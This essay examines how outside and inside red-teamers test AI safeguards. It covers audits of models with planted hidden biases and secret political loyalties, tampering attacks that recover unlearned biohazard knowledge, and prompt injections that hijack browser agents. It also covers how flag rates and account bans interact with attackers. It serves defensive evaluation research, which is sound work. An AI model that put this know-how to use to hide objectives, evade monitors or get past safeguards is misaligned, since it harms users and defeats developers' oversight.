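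With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and the next two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three were black-box tools, which work without access to the target's internals, and they used a second model to write many varied prompts. They required more control than a normal chat window offers. One of them lets the tester write the beginning of the target's reply. Without the second model to write prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

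The white-box tools did worse than these. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. With one tool, which pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

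Some white-box tools helped a lot in particular cases. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest several reasons why a tool can produce useful evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. The agent often didn't use a tool it had, or used it badly. It also misread good evidence. One report described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, which was the hidden behaviour, but the agent took this for flattery. Some tools also distracted it from methods that were working. When the agent received summaries of earlier automated tests, it questioned the model only about a third as often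 and borrowed many of its theories from the summaries.

Human testers could easily make this last mistake. A tester who receives a company's internal test reports may spend the week checking the company's theories instead of developing new ones. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might make better use of the same tools. The experiment also used planted flaws in open models, which may be easier or harder to find than flaws that develop by accident.

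A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases, comparing black-box access with and without added white-box tools. All three white-box tools helped on models with a racial bias, but steering the model's internal activity lowered the recovery score by 0.21 on models with an age bias. A tester would find it hard to know beforehand which case applied, since the purpose of the audit is to discover the kind of bias.

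### Telling auditors what to look for

Lamerton and Roger varied what auditors knew about the model, whereas the previous experiments mostly varied what auditors could do to it. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. They then used automated and hand-written questions to look for this loyalty at five levels of knowledge, which ranged from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared.

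At the three lowest levels of information, the hand-written questions never exposed the loyalty, even at the third level, where the auditor knew the circumstances but not who the politician was. Once the auditor knew the politician's identity, some methods worked, but the best of them succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

With complete information, automated audits brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But the smallest untrained model, which had no secret loyalty, also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor who knows what to look for asks very leading questions, and a model without the loyalty may give the answers they suggest.

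As a control, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the medium-sized model with other politicians' names. With hand-written questions, the audit gave a positive result 18% of the time for the correct name and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. A tester who receives a detailed tip from a system owner could run similar controls by testing a model that shouldn't have the flaw, or by using details that should make no difference.

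Access to the training data was more useful. Another AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. It could pick out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three per sample, though its precision fell as they became rarer. The method requires the real training data, which a developer who had planted a loyalty on purpose might not hand over.

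In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of help closer to what companies share. They used Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour in a target model, and other models score the result from 1 to 10. In one condition, the auditor could see records of how the target had behaved in earlier tests of similar behaviour. In another, it could borrow from a real software project to make its scenario more convincing. They tested four pairs of auditor and target, with about 20 conversations per pair in each condition.

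The earlier records raised the scores for reward hacking in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The auditors had also received a short description of the earlier test, taken from the abstract of a published paper. When Slater and colleagues gave them only that description, most of the effect remained. So the auditors seem to have benefited mainly from a better explanation of the behaviour, which anyone could have given them, and much less from private facts about the target.

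The software project had the opposite effect, lowering the reward-hacking scores from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two pairs where they were high enough to fall. A ready-made setting may have limited the auditor's freedom to invent a situation that would lead the target to reward-hack, a possibility Slater and colleagues had raised in advance. Neither kind of help had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy, the other two behaviours they studied.

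These scores measure how much bad behaviour an auditor brought out. Nobody had planted a flaw, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate audit. Still, the experiment shows that crediting the most confidential item in a package of information could be misleading. In the OpenAI and Anthropic collaborations, the testers received explanations as well as private data, and an ordinary conversation with an engineer may have helped them as much as some of the documents.

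### Changing the model itself

The strongest quantitative case for deep access comes from tests in which researchers alter the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of a small open model, each meant to lack knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with 11 kinds of attack. Five changed only the input, as an outside user could. The other six, called tampering attacks, altered the model's internal activity or its weights.

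The difference could be large. The model answered 70% of the test questions correctly before unlearning and 24% after one of the more successful unlearning methods. The best input attack raised this to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A black-box tester would probably have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone when the model still had all of it.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The chosen input attacks might have been weak, making the comparison unfair, so the authors also tried attacks that UK AISI had developed privately and that most of the authors could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 versions.

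An outside test can show only the minimum danger a model poses, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring out worse behaviour. Che and colleagues let testers change the model's weights, which they compare to designing a building for heavier loads than it will ever carry. If a model resists these attacks, it will probably also resist users who can't change its weights.

This approach can exaggerate the danger. In the example above, no input attack got past 38%, so a score of 71% may overstate what an ordinary user could achieve. This matters less for a model with published weights, since anyone can fine-tune it. If people can reach a model only through a website, the tampering result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of the danger.

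Tampering attacks can also help predict how well input attacks will work, but the gain was modest. Che and colleagues tried to predict how badly each version would do against its most damaging input attack. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when they used four input attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when they used a mixture of input and tampering attacks.

All of these models descended from one model with eight billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems. *TamperBench* (2026) should make that easier to check, because it collects tampering attacks, defences and standard tests in one toolkit, so that researchers can compare different models on the same terms.

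### Attacks on safeguards

Most of this evidence concerns things hidden in a model, such as a secret objective or knowledge that training failed to remove. The testers in the OpenAI and Anthropic collaborations, by contrast, knew what the model must not do and were looking for a way around the defences. Information that helps with one task may not help much with the other. For instance, the weights could help a tester recover suppressed knowledge, but the tester couldn't learn from them that a separate classifier never checks a certain kind of file.

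*Expanding External Access* cites Che and colleagues to support the broad claim that evaluators who can see a model's internal state can red-team it more effectively than they could by questioning it. (Stephen Casper is an author of both papers.) The cited paper supports this claim well for suppressed knowledge in a small open model, but much more weakly for the safeguards of a commercial product.

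Che and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one helpful-only. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks. But they found no clear relationship between how well tampering worked on a model and how well ordinary jailbreaks did, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering did correlate well with a private multi-message attack from the security company Haize Labs. The models' own training was the only defence in these tests, whereas much of what UK AISI and CAISI attacked consisted of classifiers, monitors and account bans.

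Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber say that designers of safeguards for AI agents have mostly had black-box attackers in mind. Their paper, *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), describes a safeguard for customer-facing agents. It checks both the customer's request and the agent's answer against descriptions of what the agent may and may not do. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice.

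Pal and colleagues also assume a black-box attacker, who can send any number of requests and read the replies but can't see the system prompt or the agent's other internals. On their benchmark, the safeguard's rate of wrongful approvals was 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a generic safeguard built on a language model. Those figures don't show how much an attacker would gain from reading the descriptions the safeguard uses.

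This was also the owner's test of its own product, and keeping an assistant on topic is a different problem from recognising a disguised question about biological weapons. UK AISI or CAISI could measure the value of inside information more directly in their work on a developer's classifiers by giving scores and design documents to some testers and withholding them from others for the first few weeks.

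## Why keep attacking from outside when the owner knows more?

Even if such a trial showed that inside information helps a great deal, it wouldn't show that companies need outsiders. A company's own staff already have that information and can use it every day without signing a contract or waiting for a login. The company could hire good attackers as staff, give them all of it, and avoid sharing secrets with outsiders.

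### What the owner can do alone

OpenAI has made this case for Atlas, its web browser. In agent mode, Atlas opens pages, clicks and types for the user. It therefore reads a lot of text written by strangers, which makes prompt injection one of its main risks. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company says it wants to stay ahead of outside attackers by using its white-box access to its models, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power.

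OpenAI built an attack engine from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The engine can send a draft attack to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning the Atlas agent would write and the actions it would take in response. The engine uses this to improve the draft, and can repeat the process several times before settling on an attack. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, and says that seeing it gives the in-house engine "an asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers.

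Most earlier automated attacks produced simple failures, such as a single wrong action. OpenAI's engine found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says that some of the engine's strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. An outside tester can report a flaw, but OpenAI could also change the system. It trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users.

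In-house teams also have many products to test. Microsoft's AI red team, formally set up in 2018, explains in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the company now builds too many AI products for people to test entirely by hand. The team wrote an open-source program, PyRIT, to automate part of the work, and says this helps it find serious flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk. Few outside groups could test that many products. Ahmad and colleagues point out that legal problems or trade secrets sometimes prevent outsiders from taking part at all.

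OpenAI published no success rates for Atlas from before or after the update, so it's hard to tell how much safer the browser became. The company expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Part of its advantage over outside testers depends on its choice to keep the agent's reasoning private. It could share that reasoning with them, as it did with its monitoring models' reasoning, but computing power and the ability to repair the product are harder to share.

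OpenAI says its engine found new attack strategies that outsiders had missed, but it doesn't say how many attacks outsiders found that the engine had missed. A company would need to know what each missed before deciding that it could do without outsiders.

### What outsiders bring

OpenAI started hardening Atlas long before its launch in October 2025. Within days of the launch, several people had posted successful prompt injections, Fortune (2025) reported. A large crowd tries many things that a small team hasn't thought of, even if its members aren't better testers than the company's staff. Outside attacks can also work against well-defended systems. In 2026, UK AISI researchers reported a fully black-box attack on strong deployed safeguards.

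CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows more clearly what outside skills can add. Its team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and in AI agent security, found two new vulnerabilities of a traditional software kind. At first the team thought the product's design would stop an attacker from using either one. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the AI agent and achieved the session takeover described earlier, which worked about half the time.

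In some circumstances, an attacker could also have used it to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

A software specialist working alone might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as harmless, and an AI specialist might never have found them. OpenAI presumably employs both kinds of specialist, yet the vulnerabilities were in the released product. Being able to work faster in-house mattered here too, but only after CAISI had found something to fix.

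CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released version, so the test wasn't completely blind. The details of the test come from OpenAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms the work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the specifics.

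Outsiders are also less likely to share the owner's assumptions. In the earlier example, a classifier never checks the files a chatbot creates. Its engineers may have tested only how well it recognises harmful text, assuming that everything the chatbot wrote would reach it. An outsider who doesn't know about the classifier may ask for a file simply because the chatbot offers that option.

Military and intelligence services have long worried about shared assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence, after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing views. The unit belonged to the service it criticised, so a tester can think differently without being an outsider. But Israeli intelligence had to create a special unit to do this, whereas an outside tester is usually free to do it from the start.

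Some of the most useful findings are things nobody had thought to look for. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, OpenAI's outside red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues say OpenAI then used the testers' data to build safeguards and automated tests for the problem. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), manual red-teaming is still critical for finding new kinds of attack, even as automated methods become more common.

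Outsiders have blind spots too. *STAR* (2024), a paper on organising human red-teaming, warns that people who can attack anything they like tend to focus on flaws that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially if they are rewarded for finding harms that are easy to spot. Their attacks also reflect their own limited experience. Ten testers with the same training may therefore contribute much less than ten times as much as one, and a company gains more by choosing testers who differ from its staff and from each other.

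An in-house tester who finds a serious flaw the week before a launch may have to ask colleagues to postpone a release they have worked on for months. An outside tester has less reason to play the flaw down, although one who hopes to be hired again still faces some pressure to do so. Ahmad and colleagues claim only that outside testing reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest", which seems about right.

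### Evidence about the real system

Outside attacks also test the system itself instead of a description of it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They consider four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. The same data, procedure or structure can produce very different models, so an auditor can establish how a particular system behaves only from the trained model. Sending it questions is the least intrusive way to do that. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights could also inspect every part, but the crash test alone provides some definite evidence about that car.

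Their argument concerns models, but it applies at least as well to finished products. Two chatbots could have the same weights and classifier, but one could have the wrong threshold or never send certain files to be checked. A design document shows what the engineers meant to build, which may differ from what they built. The configuration faults that UK AISI found in OpenAI's product seem to have been of this kind, and testers would have had trouble finding them by reading.

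The owner's staff can attack the product as a customer would, but they may find it hard to ignore what they know, and they often work with test versions that lack some of the safeguards. Of the types of access that Ahmad and colleagues compare, only access to the released product includes all the safeguards, such as policy enforcement and the systems that detect misuse and respond to it. The drawback of testing at that stage is that users already have access too.

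Cen and Alur go a little too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. A company could give auditors a different version from the one its customers get, and a model might recognise the test and behave better. They list this problem elsewhere in the paper among the concerns an auditor may have.

Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access isn't always enough. Around 2017, part of Facebook's ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor who had seen the training objective might have led the company to reconsider it sooner. So their argument supports outside testing as a minimum, which inside information can usefully supplement.

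### Estimating what both teams missed

Comparing the results of two separate teams also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the owner's staff find 20 flaws in a chatbot and an outside team finds 15, with five flaws on both lists. Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 flaws.

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to count the frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. The share of marked frogs in that batch should be about the same as the share in the whole pond. This method is called capture-recapture, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using it for security flaws in software.

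In the chatbot example, 5 of the outsiders' 15 flaws were already on the staff's list. If the outsiders' flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, the staff have found about a third of the total, and so the total is about three times 20:

*N* = (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60

The teams know of 30 flaws, so about 30 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists had shared three flaws, the estimate would have been 100, and with eight it would have been about 38. Geer recommends a slightly different formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving (21 × 16) ÷ 6 − 1 = 55.

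How a company should respond depends on the total number of flaws. Geer discusses the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing the 30 known flaws removes half of them if the chatbot has 60, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000. In the second case, the company might do better to redesign the safeguards.

The calculation works only if the teams search independently. If the owner gives the outsiders the staff's list before they start, they may skip everything on it to avoid repeating work, and report 15 new flaws. The overlap is then zero, and the formula gives no estimate. Or they may use the list as a guide, confirm 12 of the 20 flaws and find three more. The estimate is then (20 × 15) ÷ 12 = 25, which suggests that only two flaws remain beyond the 23 the teams know of. The outsiders report 15 flaws in the same chatbot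 both times, so the results differ only because of how they used the list.

Repairs cause a similar problem, because the outsiders can't find a flaw that the staff have already fixed. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the method in which one team leaves its flaws unfixed to see whether a second team finds them. Few companies would want to do this with a product in use, but a company could repair the public version and keep an old copy for the test.

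Some flaws are also easier to find than others. Suppose the chatbot has 130 flaws, 10 of them easy to find and 120 hard. The staff find 8 easy and 12 hard ones, and the outsiders find 5 easy and 10 hard ones. If the teams work independently, they should have about four easy flaws in common (8 × 5 ÷ 10) and one hard flaw (12 × 10 ÷ 120). The lists again contain 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 on both, so the estimate is again 60. This time it is less than half the true number, because both teams found a much larger share of the easy flaws than of the hard ones.

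Geer cites a remedy from a 1993 study of software design reviews, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. In this example, that gives the correct totals of 10 easy flaws and 120 hard ones. But the estimate for hard flaws depends on the single hard flaw that both teams found. If they had happened to find two hard flaws in common, the estimate would have fallen to 60.

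Experience with ordinary software suggests that low estimates are common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. The chatbot has only two teams, while Geer proposes at least three independent penetration tests of the same target.

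The estimate can also be too high. If the staff mostly find flaws in the classifiers and the outsiders mostly find flaws in the connected software, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each team has found nearly everything in its own area. Different skills are a good reason to bring in outsiders, but they make this estimate less reliable.

With AI systems, it isn't even clear what counts as one flaw. If two teams get past the same classifier with different wordings, they may have found one flaw or two. Counting every wording separately would make the overlap tiny and the estimate huge, while counting each classifier as one flaw would make the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. The teams would have to agree on a rule before comparing their lists.

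These problems make the figure of 60 too unreliable to publish as a measurement, but it's useful as a warning. If two capable teams spend weeks on the same kinds of attack and find mostly different flaws, the owner has good reason to think a third team would find more.

### Why the blind phase should come first

The blind phase, in which testers work without inside information and record what they find, comes before the informed phase, in which they receive the owner's information. The main reason for this order is that testers can't forget the owner's list of flaws once they have read it, and after that they can't produce an independent list of their own.

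Summaries of earlier tests influenced the AI auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, and other documents, such as a safeguard design document, might similarly draw testers towards the defences that the owner considers important. This often helps in the informed phase, but it makes testers less likely to find by chance something the owner overlooked.

However, two blind days would use up a large part of a one-week test, and the testers may learn little in that time because searching without feedback can be very slow, as the lock example showed. OpenAI says that inside access made UK AISI's work more efficient. Any serious flaw that testers would have found sooner with help also stays open longer, and real attackers may find it in the meantime.

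A few days of blind testing may also tell the owner little about patient attackers, who may have months. And once a product is public, thousands of people attack it for free and without inside information, as they did with Atlas. Relying on them is risky, though, because those who find the best attacks may keep quiet about them.

How much withholding information slows testers down depends partly on how much the owner holds back. To keep the testers' list of flaws independent of its own, the owner mainly needs to withhold what its staff have found and anything that would reveal those findings. CAISI already knew something about ChatGPT Agent's architecture when it attacked the released product, and it still found vulnerabilities that OpenAI hadn't fixed. In a test lasting several weeks, a few days without any inside information seem well worth the delay. If the testers have only one week,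 the owner could give them most of its information immediately and withhold the list of known flaws for the first day or two.

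## What does a flaw found with inside help say about real attackers?

Testers who do a blind phase and then an informed phase produce two sets of findings, which the owner should read differently. Suppose the tester in the chatbot example fails in the blind phase, then sees the request's score of 0.53, reworks the request and gets a harmful answer. The chatbot has a flaw, but a criminal can't see the scores and might never find it.

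OpenAI raised this problem about UK AISI's testers, whose inside help and freedom from bans it called "resources and conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to". The point is fair, though a company has an interest in saying this about flaws in its own product. An attack that succeeds with inside help may make a product look more dangerous than it is today. But real attackers may have more time than testers, so a failed attack without inside help may make the product look safer than it is.

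### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw. If it does, an informed tester would find the flaw 80% of the time and a blind tester 30% of the time. Neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there.

Imagine 200 such chatbots, 100 with a flaw and 100 without. The informed tester finds 80 of the flaws and gives the other 120 chatbots a clean result. Twenty of those 120 have a flaw, so the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. The blind tester finds only 30 flaws and gives 170 clean results, 70 of them to chatbots with a flaw. The chance of a flaw is then 70 ÷ 170, or about 41%, which is not much lower than the 50% the owner started with.

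This is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the tester would find it, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

In this example, about five clean blind tests would reassure the owner as much as one clean informed test, provided the five were independent of one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that people easily get this count wrong. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. For another trial, someone else has to start from the beginning.

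The 80% and 30% are invented, and owners rarely know the real figures. Kaur proposes that testers try their method on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. An owner could do something similar for safeguards by keeping an old version of the chatbot with a known flaw and counting how many blind and informed testers find it. According to Kaur, developers often build suitable reference models, but almost none publish how often their methods succeed on them. Without that rate, a test that finds nothing is very hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when the red team had limited access or resources.

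Clean results from fixed lists of prompts are limited too, since even a long list can miss a rare failure. Kaur calculates that a perfect score on 520 prompts shows only that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.57%, with 95% confidence, and only for prompts like the ones in the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that the probability of a failure nobody has yet seen eventually falls to zero, but the proof assumes that inputs keep coming at random from the same source, and attackers don't pick their inputs at random.

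### What a successful attack is worth

When a test succeeds, the blind result is the more alarming one. To see why, split the serious flaws into easy ones, which an ordinary attacker could find, and hard ones, which usually take inside information to find. Say that half are easy and half are hard. The blind tester finds 50% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, and the informed tester finds 90% and 70%. (These average out to the same 30% and 80% as before.)

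Among 100 chatbots with a flaw, the informed tester finds 45 easy flaws and 35 hard ones, so a flaw found this way has a 56% chance of being easy. The blind tester finds 25 easy flaws and 5 hard ones, so the chance is 83%. The informed tester's success shows that the flaw exists, but it raises the chance that ordinary attackers could find it only from 50% to 56%.

If testers miss the same flaw in the blind phase but find it in the informed phase, the chance that it is easy drops to about 42%, assuming that success in one phase doesn't affect success in the other. Testers lose the information from the failed blind attempts if they don't record which phase each finding came from.

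Kaur argues more generally that a method which works on safe and unsafe systems alike proves little, however often it works. This problem affects even the best government testers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so finding one in another system doesn't tell customers much about whether that system is better or worse protected than its rivals.

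The effort needed to find a flaw is far more informative than the fact that one was found. AISI jailbroke two models released six months apart, but for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

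Someone should check that a reported success is real before anyone draws conclusions from it. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on penetration testing with language models, describes a red-teaming program that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By the paper's estimate, software that grades replies by searching for certain words catches about 90% of real successes but also flags about 30% of harmless replies. If 10 attacks in 1,000 really work, such software will report 9 of them along with 297 false alarms, so only about 3% of its reported successes will be real.

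### How account bans change the picture

A real attacker also has to avoid getting banned, which UK AISI's testers didn't have to do. Suppose that developing an attack takes 400 queries, that a monitor flags each query with a probability of 5%, and that ten flags bring a ban. The attacker should expect 400 × 0.05 = 20 flags, twice the number that brings a ban. The chance of getting no flags is 0.95^400, or about one in a billion.

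The attacker can be flagged nine times without being banned, though. The chance of finishing the attack with nine or fewer flags is about one in 240. On average, the ban would come after 200 queries, halfway through the attack. A tester with bans switched off could complete an attack that nearly every real attacker in this example would have to abandon.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the most fragile is that the flags are independent. If a monitor flags every attack of one style and no others, and 5% of attackers use that style, the average flag rate is still 5%, but the other 95% of attackers are never flagged. The average rate from a test can't distinguish this monitor from the one in the example, so testers should also report how the flags were spread across attacks.

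The example also assumes that the owner acts on the flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a less automatic process for the company's flagship model of September 2026. Accounts that reach a risk threshold, which varies by product, may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The review can lead to extra monitoring, tighter restrictions or a ban.

Flags also have to accumulate against the right person. A business that builds on OpenAI's model may send requests from thousands of customers, and OpenAI can attribute flags to one of them only if the business attaches an identifier to each request. Bans are also less useful if a banned person can easily come back.

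Finally, the person who uses an attack may not be the one who developed it. They may use a published jailbreak or one that worked on another system. With a 5% flag rate, a person who needs only five queries has a 77% chance of attracting no flags and cannot reach ten flags.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to account for bans without letting them stop the test. The paper, which has several co-authors from UK AISI, describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the time their attack took. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. If regaining access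 took three days, an attack that drew 20 flags, enough for two bans, would have six days added to its time.

The penalty also gives testers a reason to avoid flags. Without a penalty, they may send careless queries that a real attacker wouldn't risk, and the flag count will be too high. Inside information lowers the count, because a tester who can see classifier scores may need 50 queries where an outsider needs thousands. OpenAI reported that UK AISI's late universal attacks drew many flags even though the testers had help. This makes OpenAI's conclusion that an outsider would probably get caught more plausible. But OpenAI didn't say whether the testers were trying to avoid flags, so it's hard to tell which effect was larger.

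### Could attackers get the same help?

Many security specialists would object to the assumption, made so far, that attackers will continue to lack the information the testers had. Designs leak, and the number of people who know about a safeguard grows with every engineer, contractor and outside tester who works on it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An employee could also sell or use the information. If the chatbot's threshold and scoring rules became public, anyone could do what the informed testers did, and the blind test would be out of date.

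Secrecy is also a weak defence in itself, as Kerckhoffs argued about ciphers. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its Astra safeguards and leaves some details out of the public version because attackers might find them useful. That seems sensible, but it implies that the safeguards would be somewhat weaker if everyone knew how they worked.

Attackers also improve, perhaps quickly. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told AI models to take control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Breaking into a network is a different problem from getting past a chatbot's safeguards, but the speed of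 the change suggests that if testers need classifier scores to find an attack this year, a better attack engine may be able to find it without them next year.

These are good reasons to fix flaws that testers find with inside help. They don't show that such flaws are as urgent as the ones outsiders can already find, because delay and cost stop a lot of people. Clymer and colleagues try to measure this with a simple model. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests a person could get answered per day by an unprotected model, and let *E*(*r*) be the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If *P* is the person's chance of causing serious harm after a given amount of time, then

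*P*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *P*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and could get two a day from an unprotected model, finishing in 30 days. If the safeguards add 45 days, the project takes 75. Now suppose 100 people would spend 30 days on the project but only 20 would spend 75. Although anyone patient enough can beat the safeguards, 80 of the 100 people would give up first.

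The delay has to be large compared with attackers' resources. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice attacker may have almost $30,000 to spend, so a $300 cost would deter hardly anyone.

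Shared jailbreaks are the biggest problem for this reply, because once one patient person has found a jailbreak, others can use it without the delay. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release, to let testers look for jailbreaks online as criminals would, and to respond within a month when the estimated risk gets too high. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, because misuse projects take time. That would give the developer enough time to react. But they call the simulation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and accept that it doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

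An owner should probably treat a flaw found with inside help as a forecast of where the defences will fail if the information gets out or attackers get better. The best guide to how soon that might happen is how difficult the attack would be for an outsider.

### What a test report should state

Readers can't make any of these judgments unless the test report describes what access and information the testers had, which protections the owner switched off, how much effort the attack took, how many flags it set off, and whether the testers repeated it on the live system. The table compares this list with what OpenAI published about four private red-teaming firms that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

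| Condition | Why readers need it | What OpenAI published about the four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Access and information | A real attacker may lack it | Grey-box access through a testing interface, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards blocked a request |
| Settings switched off | A missing protection might have stopped the attack | Nothing on whether account bans applied |
| Effort | It shows who could afford the attack, or how hard the testers tried before giving up | No hours and no number of testers |
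| Flags | They show whether the owner would have noticed | No figure |
| Repeat on the live system | The test version may differ from the product | A statement that testing continues after release, but no results from it |

The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid while leaving the model good at the task. Finding nothing is more informative when the testers have inside information, as these did. But without knowing how many hours the firms spent testing, readers can't tell whether the firms' chance of finding a flaw was closer to 80% or to 30%.

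OpenAI gives more detail about its own automated attacks. One part of them used about 200,000 GPU-hours (an hour of work by one AI chip, here standardised to an older Nvidia model), counting only the computing power for the model under attack. OpenAI says its red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and that this made jailbreaks easier to find. Some of the jailbreaks they found gave help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. It doesn't estimate how many queries an outsider would have needed to find the same jailbreaks, or how many flags they would have raised.

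Reports of effort also need to state which kinds of request the figures cover. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of UK AISI, the same model takes about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A report that gave only the five-hour figure would make the model look 30 times harder to attack than it is for most purposes. OpenAI's 2025 account of its biological safeguards gives a total of more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns but doesn't break the hours down by finding.

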